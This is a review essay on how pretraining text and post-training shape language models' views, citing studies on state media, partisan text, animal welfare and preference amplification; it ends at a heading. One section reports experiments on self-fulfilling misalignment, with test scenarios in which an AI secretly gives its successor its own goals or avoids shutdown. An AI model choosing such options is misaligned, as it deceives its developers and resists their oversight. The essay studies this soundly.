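*Rewriting History* (2025) describes one procedure. Researchers take a copy of a model saved partway through training, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of text, and train the copy on the edited batch. They then compare its behaviour with that of the model trained on the original batch. Any measurable difference is the causal effect of the edit. It shows that the edited property is one cause of the behaviour, but there may be others, as there were in the paper's experiments.

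### Two ways to change the text

Experiments on models' views mostly use one of two designs. In further pretraining, researchers train a finished model on more text of a chosen kind. This takes little enough computing to repeat with several kinds of text, but the new text comes last, and the most recent training text tends to influence models more. In pretraining from scratch, researchers train several models on text that is the same except for one component. They can mix that component in throughout, as it would be in ordinary training, but this takes a lot of computing. Each model in Tice and colleagues' experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100 chips.

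Both designs need a suitable comparison. Suppose a model's answers agree with a government's policies 40% of the time, and 70% of the time after further pretraining on that government's newspapers. If the same amount of ordinary web text in the same language raises agreement to 55%, only 15 of the 30 points are due to the newspapers, because ordinary text in that language would have produced the other 15.

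Adding a certain kind of document to the training text can show that such documents are able to change a model's views, but not that the quantity of them found on the web produced the views existing models have. Removing them tests this more directly, but requires training a new model without them.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two small models on partisan text. The models were GPT-2, which continues a text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. The text came from six collections of similar size, three of news and three of Reddit posts, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from each source.

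The researchers measured the models' views with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" filling the blank in a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which another model classified.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to either extreme.

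Feng and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, and the partisan text affected the results. On hate speech against Black people, the version that had read left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the version that had read right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning version scored 86.9. The gaps are small, and the collections differed in subject and vocabulary as well as politics. Still, the results suggest that the partisan text affected more than the models' answers to a political quiz.

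The study by Feng and colleagues was good early evidence that training text can change a model's political answers, but it is a weak guide to the size of the effect. They acknowledge that the Political Compass focuses on Western debates and that critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

### Following government text into chatbots' answers

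Nobody outside the AI companies can change the training text of a commercial model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this with six linked studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. Most of the studies concern China, where the government sends newspapers scripts to print, and researchers can search for the scripts' distinctive wording.

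The team first checked whether this wording appears in training data. They compared about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl, with what they call state-coordinated media. The latter consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

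Two documents counted as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. For two documents that each contain 100 different sequences, this means sharing at least 20. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the government's wording in the training data.

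Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many documents matching state-coordinated media as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copied state text on any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia itself. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated media still had 12 times as many matches.

Companies might have filtered this text out of their own collections, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest, allowing for small differences. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

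The official slogans were harder to guess than the other phrases. In a sample of web text, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6.5% of the state-coordinated ones. The slogans were therefore probably in the models' training data, though this doesn't show that they affected the models' opinions.

### The experiment with three kinds of Chinese text

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving further pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. One copy of the model trained on scripted news, a second on government-controlled but unscripted news from the same newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

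The researchers then gave the original model and all the copies the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English. They asked each model 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answer was more favourable to China than the original model's.

After training on 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in English. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

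The 80% figure is the share of answers judged more favorable to the government than the original model's, not the share that praised it. A score of 50% would mean no overall change, and a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. Some answers did reverse. For example, the original model said that China is an autocracy, while the copy with the most scripted news called it a democratic country. The original model had already called local elections fair "to a certain extent", so that answer had less room to change. GPT-4o also rated each answer on its own, and these ratings moved in the same direction.

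The two comparison collections rule out different explanations. If any Chinese text would have had the same effect, the web pages should have worked as well as the scripted news, and if any news about Chinese politics would have, so should the unscripted articles. The second comparison is stricter because the researchers matched each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar topic, year and length. However, the topics were broad, such as "business and finance", and the researchers left out the 12.7% of scripted articles that had no match.

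The gap between scripted and unscripted news also understates the state's influence, because the government controls both kinds and the gap measures only what the scripts add.

Waight and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to commercial models. The scripted news was the last Chinese text used to train the model, and they expect text used late in training to have more influence. They also don't know how closely their training resembles a company's. The result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect shrank when they translated the instruction training into Chinese. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text, which probably made the new articles more influential.

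### Testing the prediction on commercial models

If Chinese state media influences commercial models in this way, they should be more favourable to China when people ask in Chinese. The fourth study tested this on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that raters could compare them in one language. On questions about China, nine raters chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on other questions.

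That second figure is an average, and it hides differences in both directions. On some of these questions the raters mostly preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt, and on others the answer from the English one. In a version of the test with language models as judges, the Chinese answers were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well. This could be because Chinese state media is friendly to both countries, but the study did not test that explanation.

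The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had really asked, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found a similar result.

The biggest remaining doubt is that people may write more warmly about their own country whether or not the government controls the press. To help address this, Waight and colleagues' sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They put almost 5,000 questions to four commercial models, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government than the English ones did. In countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. National pride alone should have made the local-language answers warmer in those countries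 too.

The models in the paper were out of date by the time it was published. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern across 38 countries. They also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

Waight and colleagues argue that media control is the best single explanation for all six results, though they accept that each result could have another cause. They seem right to me about the general direction of the effect. Countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in other ways, such as how many of their people write online, and companies may train their models differently in different languages. But those explanations would also have to account for the third study, in which the researchers changed the text themselves. We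 don't know how large the effect is in commercial models, because nobody has trained one without the state-coordinated text.

### Training from scratch on different accounts of AI

Tice and colleagues did train models without the text in question, though on a different subject and a much smaller scale. They were testing the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them. The web contains many stories and warnings about such systems. A model that learns from them that AI systems misbehave may then misbehave when someone tells it that it is an AI.

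The researchers trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model used the ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, along with negative stories about other intelligent machines and non-human characters. They replaced the removed documents, 9.3% of the pretraining set, by repeating others. For the last two models, they added about 1% machine-written text to the ordinary text, describing well-behaved AI systems for one model and badly behaved ones for the other.

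To measure the result, they wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must choose between making it follow the developers' goals and secretly making it follow the AI's own. The bad option always gives the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

The machine-written documents covered 2,671 of these questions. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included research papers, news articles and film plots, and usually explained why the AI rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would carry over to new situations.

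This table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over fully to the held-out questions. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others.

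A model that picks between two options at random will choose the bad one 50% of the time. So will a model that always picks the first option, since the researchers presented the options in both orders. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time. On average, neither had much preference for good or bad behaviour, although each may have had strong preferences on particular questions. The documents about good behaviour gave a model a clear preference for good behaviour.

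The model trained without AI discussion is the best evidence that ordinary web text makes models behave worse, because it is the only case where the researchers removed natural text. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable, neutral and alarming, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't show that frightening stories were responsible. Without any particular idea of how an AI behaves, the model may have answered as a responsible person would.

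### The same models after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of the pretraining text persisted through more than two million example conversations, although the post-training barely covered the specific risks in the questions.

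Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did, although more often than the model that had read good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train not to behave badly. They compare this with research in which models that had seen toxic text were easier to make safe.

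The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The same model had also started to behave better early in midtraining, when its training data still contained the same proportion of text about bad behaviour, and they could not find a reason. When they added the bad examples only near the end of training, some of the harm did last through post-training. So the same documents can make the final model better or worse than the ordinary one, depending on when they appear in training.

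Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to the text without AI discussion, either throughout training or only during midtraining. Adding them only during midtraining took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, yet the base model chose the bad option 2.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% when they were added throughout. A small amount of text late in training can therefore have as much effect as a large amount spread throughout. For this reason, experiments with further pretraining, such as Waight and colleagues', probably overstate the effect the same documents would have if they were scattered at random among trillions of training tokens.

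### What the questions can and cannot measure

Each synthetic document described an AI facing much the same choice as in one of the test questions and gave the right answer, with reasons. Simple memorization of those answers can't explain the results on the held-out questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same style, so a model could do well on both by learning to pick whichever action sounds more like the AI in the documents.

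Two further results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. The four models hardly differed on a standard test of personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. Tice and colleagues also tried stories instead of the targeted documents, rewriting 5,219 public-domain works such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a good and loyal AI companion. The stories came to about 880 million tokens, more than the 500 million of targeted documents used in midtraining, but changed the models' choices far less. Many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and a model with only 6.9 billion parameters may not be able to apply a story's lesson to a question about its own shutdown.

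Choosing an option is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. These models were too weak to use tools or carry out a plan, so the researchers could only measure what the models predicted an AI would do. A larger model might generalise better from the same documents, or it might learn to give the approved answer on a test and act differently elsewhere.

Each condition also had only one training run. The published error ranges cover variation between eight wordings of the questions, but not between models trained on the same text in different random orders. That kind of variation is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 45% to 9%, particularly since the fall also appeared on the held-out questions and in versions with later insertion. The rise from 45% to 51% could easily be chance.

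### Which sentences shift a model

Researchers have also changed how a text is written while keeping its subject the same. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing about animal welfare. For each feature, they wrote 100 pairs of short passages in which only one passage had the feature. For example, in a pair about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, one passage refers to a "moral duty" to free it and the other to a "protocol".

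They trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it, then compared the two. For each feature, they repeated this five times with different random settings, using the base models Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B.

The test had 50 questions, each with one answer in favour of animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but came to a different conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary about animals, so a model could not score well just by having become used to words such as "suffering". The preference score is

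(1/n) ln p(A) − (1/m) ln p(B),

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the pro-welfare answer and the other one, and n and m are their lengths in tokens. A positive score means that the model finds the pro-welfare answer more likely, token for token. The table shows how much higher the score was with each feature than without it.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
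|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative words ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
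| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A tenth feature, first-person narration, made no significant difference to either model. A rise of 0.192 multiplies the ratio between the two answers' average token probabilities by about 1.21.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position when the text asserts one, but learns only the scene when the text merely describes a scene. The results for moral vocabulary fit this conclusion well. Those for certainty fit less well, because the passages expressed certainty about facts, such as whether sensors had detected an animal, and took no moral position on them.

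Style may explain that case better. The researchers note that the pro-welfare answers in their test were slightly more direct, while the others made more concessions. After 100 hedged passages, a model could favour the answers with more concessions because they sound similar to the passages. Certainty and hedging are also nearly opposites, so they should have opposite effects of similar size. They did on Llama, but on Mistral hedging had a clear effect and certainty had almost none.

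The models' initial views also affect how to interpret the results. Before any extra training, both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score started at 0.774 and fell to 0.688 after training on passages that expressed certainty, and to 0.496 after training on passages that did not. Confident writing therefore weakened Llama's support for animal welfare, but by less than writing without certainty did. Moral vocabulary, evaluative words and severe harm were the only features whose presence raised Llama's score above its starting point.

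This result is useful for anyone who wants to measure the views in a body of text. Two collections could have equal numbers of documents for and against a policy, and the same number of tokens, but influence a model differently because one side writes with more conviction. Counting supporters and opponents, as Ceron and colleagues did, would miss the difference. But the evidence comes from small models and very small amounts of text, and the effects were mostly weaker on the larger model.

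### How long the change lasts

In a related experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents that linked helpful AI systems with compassion for animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions normally consider, and contained no moral instructions. The resulting model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers, but the effect soon disappeared.

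Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, because the first model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on 0.19 million. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers that sounded like its own writing. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

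Tice and colleagues' effect lasted through hundreds of times as many examples. Their models were trained on about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare model, spread throughout pretraining. Early exposure does not seem to have been essential, because a version trained on synthetic documents only in the last 1% of base training kept most of the benefit after post-training. It chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout. But even that version was trained on about 100 times as many synthetic tokens as the animal-welfare model. The amount of synthetic text is therefore a likelier reason for the difference than its timing, although the two experiments also used different training methods and tested different views.

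## Separating the effect of the training text from that of later training

Tice and colleagues gave the same post-training to base models trained on different text, and some of the differences between the models remained. With models that companies have already released, researchers usually just ask a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions, and attribute any difference in the answers to post-training.

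Comparing a base model with its assistant shows what post-training did to that model, but not how much the assistant's view depends on the training text. Suppose a base model has a stance score of 0.3 on some policy and its assistant has a score of 0.6. This doesn't mean that half of the assistant's view came from the text. If the same post-training would also have taken a base model with a score of −0.3 to 0.6, the assistant's view doesn't depend on the text at all. If it would have taken that model only to 0, the view depends heavily on the text.

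### Seven base models and their assistants

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral AI, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones. The questions were about invented disputes between real countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably.

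The researchers used 28 pairs of countries and asked their questions in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and asked which country acted less justifiably. Their main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answer when the question was reversed.

The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's, so zero means no preference. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, a 46% probability of choosing the answer that favoured China. The assistant version scored +2.91, or 95%. The shift of 3.06 multiplied the odds by about 21.

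| Chinese model | Base | Assistant | Probability of siding with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 46% → 95% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% → 54% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 19% → 48% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 38% → 33% |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as having shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region, with Yi as the exception. If both directions were equally likely for each model, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight, so this result is not statistically significant. A test that also used the size of the shifts was significant (p = 0.032).

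However, two of the six are doubtful. The model that Zhipu released as GLM's base behaves as if it had already been through some post-training. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04% in English, so its preference between them means little. Without these two, the count is four out of five, which is weak evidence of a general rule about developers. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

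Qwen still favoured China at odds of about 4 to 1 when told to be as neutral as possible. Among invented countries, it favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavoured the English-sounding Bretherland. But when it explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, the odds fell to 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices were split almost evenly over 60 answers. The forced choice therefore exaggerates the preference a user would see in a longer answer.

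### Whether a neutral base model is really neutral

The conclusion that post-training created these preferences depends on the base models having had none, and multiple-choice opinion questions may not be able to show that. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put such questions to three base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not treat the answers as preferences.

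Averaging over the order of the options can make this habit look like neutrality. Suppose a base model gives the first option a probability of 95%, whichever country it names. The log-odds for China are +2.94 when China comes first and −2.94 when it comes second, so they average zero. Averaging can still reveal a preference. If the model gave China 97% when it came first, and the other country 92% when that came first, the average log-odds for China would be about +0.5. But a model whose answers depend only on the order of the options will score zero whatever it has learned about China.

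*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that base models' answers to survey questions were close to evenly spread once averaged over every order of the options. Bladon and Bent checked how much probability each model put on the two permitted answers, and most of their base models put more than 99% there. However, a model that always picks the first option would also pass that check. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have preferences that the questions failed to bring out.

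Other methods do find preferences in base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score an assistant's replies during post-training and are usually built from existing language models. Reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the original base models gave to words. The differences remained when they trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data. So pretraining can influence an assistant both through its own base model and through the model that scores its replies.

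### When views change during post-training

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant also doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

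Training on example answers quickly shifted the models' answers toward those in the examples. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of the training. In Alpaca, a machine-written collection, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15 but hardly changed the share of neutral ones. Developers use both collections mostly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in views were probably side effects.

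Two standard sets of preference pairs had less influence. The preferred and rejected replies usually took the same position and differed in style or length, so they did little to favor one position over another. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, though not all were small. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

They then wrote 9,453 pairs in which the two replies took opposite positions. When the preferred replies supported immigration, training on these pairs with DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53, while a variant called SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, a reward-based method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, had no effect. When the preferred replies opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the model had rarely expressed that view before.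 DPO seems to strengthen an existing view more easily than it reverses one.

The content of the pairs also explains a result from Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each training stage. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), the ordinary assistant first showed a preference for harmless options during DPO. DPO had no such effect on the version trained for long reasoning. The ordinary assistant's pairs compared ways of replying to a user, while the reasoning model's pairs compared a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's.

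Some leanings change less. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the small model OLMo 2 1B scored 0.591 on a test of social stereotypes after training on example answers, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of training on rewards. The first score was measured after the first stage of post-training, so the model's score could have changed more during that stage.

### How a majority in the data becomes a larger one

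Liu and colleagues measured amplification by controlling how one-sided the post-training data was. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 rewordings of half the questions and used them to build 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They left the other half of the questions out of training.

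Their agreement score is

Agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score lies from an even split than the training data does, on the same side.

Suppose 70% of the training answers come from Democrats. After training, the model gives the Democratic answer to 90 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 10. The agreement score is 0.9, and the amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If Democrats supplied 30% of the answers and the model agreed with them on 10% of the questions, the amplification would also be 0.2, but in the Republicans' favour.

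The researchers compared five sequences of training methods. All began with training on example answers, and some then used DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a reward method in which the model writes eight answers to a question and is trained to favour those that score above the average of the eight. The data before the last stage was balanced, so only the last stage could introduce a lean. This table shows the amplification scores averaged over three base models and three comparisons of groups (by party, education and religion). The highest possible average is 0.25.

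| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Example answers, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Example answers, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Example answers, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Example answers, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

Training with example answers and DPO amplified most, and finishing with GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a confident model learns little from GRPO, because eight identical answers earn much the same reward, leaving no better answer to reinforce. This would explain why GRPO had the weakest effect after DPO, which makes models confident.

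The models' lean carried over to new questions in a weaker form, even though their amplification scores there were negative. For example, if 80% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.7, the amplification is −0.1, but the model still leans Democratic. Amplification itself was mostly confined to subjects that the post-training data covered.

Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most likely answer, so a model that has learned a 70–30 split perfectly still gets an agreement score of 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five sequences, with the largest drop for example answers alone, but it did not disappear.

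Reasoning before answering removed most of the models' exaggeration of the lean in their training data. They still picked up the lean, but their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. These models had also trained on examples with written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that asking an ordinary assistant to think first would help.

### Undoing a preference

The methods that amplify a preference most are not always the hardest to reverse. Liu and colleagues first trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on example answers, giving them political preferences that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy further on data with different proportions of the two parties' answers.

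A second round of training on example answers could bring every copy back to an even split when 40% to 60% of the answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they started, and neutralising a strong preference took a clear majority of answers from the other side. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 copies never reached an even split, whatever data was used. The same was true of 5 copies of Qwen3 8B and 8 of OLMo 2 7B.

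Two models can also give the same answers but differ in how easily a prompt changes them. The researchers told models trained in two stages to ignore the question and give the other party's answer. This reversed 39% of answers from models that were neutral after the first stage and became Democratic in the second, but only 14% from models that were Democratic throughout. Comparing only final answers would therefore miss some effects of an early preference.

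### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's political preferences pass to the student when the training material contains no political questions. They chose pairs of teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of general knowledge or a set of mathematics problems. They then trained students from three model families on the answers.

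The measure was the difference between the agreement scores of the two teachers' students. It was positive for every type of teacher training, every student, every subject and every pair of groups. Even students trained only on mathematics answers leaned towards their teacher's group. The lean also appeared on opinion questions the teacher had never trained on.

This makes it harder to say where an assistant's views come from. WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, so a new model that trains on it may acquire views that another company's training produced. Filtering political subjects out of such data may not prevent this. Researchers would need to know both models' training histories to trace these views to human writing.

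### How the text and post-training can both matter

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, while Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between models' political views and their text. They disagree partly because the two studies asked about different subjects. Web text contains many arguments about welfare and the environment, which a base model can continue, but far fewer about which side was right in an unnamed airspace dispute between Canada and Indonesia. Bladon and Bent's scenarios also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese sources are most distinctive, so a base model could be neutral in their test and still have learned a clear position on those subjects.

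Post-training may also strengthen a lean that came from the pretraining text, as seems to have happened with Olmo 3. Post-training on the data for the earlier OLMo 2 would have this effect. Ceron and colleagues found fewer than 3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its pretraining text, but almost 12 in the example answers used for post-training.

The geopolitical results show signs of the same process. Every base model except GLM scored slightly against China, from −0.15 to −0.73, though the lowest score means odds of 2 to 1 against China, which is more than a slight preference. The three Western assistants moved further in the same direction. Strengthening an existing preference cannot explain the result for Qwen, because its base model had no clear preference and its assistant strongly favoured China.

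Some experiments have changed models' views by changing the pretraining text, and others by changing the post-training data, so I doubt that either stage determines the views in general. The result probably depends on how one-sided the material is at each stage and whether the post-training data covers the subject. A better test would train four models, one for each combination of two kinds of pretraining text and two kinds of post-training data. Comparing the models' views on a subject would show whether the pretraining text or the post-training data affected them more.

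### Developers' ideology and the language of the question

Comparisons of finished assistants can't separate the effect of the training text from that of later training, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that developers put their own views into models. The best-known comparison, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*), asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for an opinion. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure.

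Western models rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more highly than American models answering in English did, while the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians more highly. American models also differed from one another, with Google's Gemini favouring figures with progressive values and xAI's Grok favouring those associated with national sovereignty.

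Buyl and colleagues argue that text in different languages can't be the whole explanation, because the developer's region mattered as well as the language of the question. But the design choices they have in mind include selecting the pretraining text as well as post-training, and they did not try to identify the cause. They also did not measure the creators' ideology. In Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, co-author Tijl De Bie compares the models with common perceptions of the creators' views. The models don't always match those perceptions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations.

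Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also treat some countries unevenly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that two large Qwen3.5 models were especially inconsistent on conflicts involving China. Their scores for uneven treatment were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for those conflicts than for other pairs of countries, while the gap for other developers' models was at most 0.55. Without results for the matching base models, it's unclear which stage of training was responsible.

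The language of the question has a less consistent effect. Bladon and Bent found that five of the seven assistants favoured China more when the question was in Chinese, but two favoured it less. All seven base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Assistants did not shift significantly more than base models, so post-training may not have caused the language effect. The Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have led the models to continue in that style.

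Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found hardly any differences in models' political opinions between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They tested 15 multilingual models on 239 policy statements and analysed the six that answered most consistently. The models' overall political leaning did not differ significantly by language, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian supported environmental protection somewhat more than those in English.

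They then used DPO to move two of the models left or right, training only on statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' views shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. Post-training in one language can therefore change an assistant's politics in others.

This seems to conflict with Waight and colleagues' finding that state media makes models more favourable to a government in its own language. But the models that Weeber and colleagues call "unaligned" were already assistants, and the term means only that they had no extra political training. Their earlier post-training, often largely in English, may have removed differences that the base models had. The five languages also belong mainly to countries with a relatively free press, for which Waight and colleagues' results suggest little difference. Views can also partly transfer between languages, as they did in Waight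 and colleagues' training experiment. Weeber and colleagues did not test Chinese, Arabic or any other non-Western language, and the two studies would be most likely to disagree on those.

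## Comparing models trained on old books with models trained on the web

Most of the experiments so far changed only part of a model's training text. A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so nearly all of its training text differs from that of a model trained on the web. If a model's views come from its training text, a model trained on old books should have old-fashioned views. If training on a wide range of text is enough to produce mature judgement, it should also have mature judgement, because it is still trained on far more text than any person could read.

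### A model that stops in 1930

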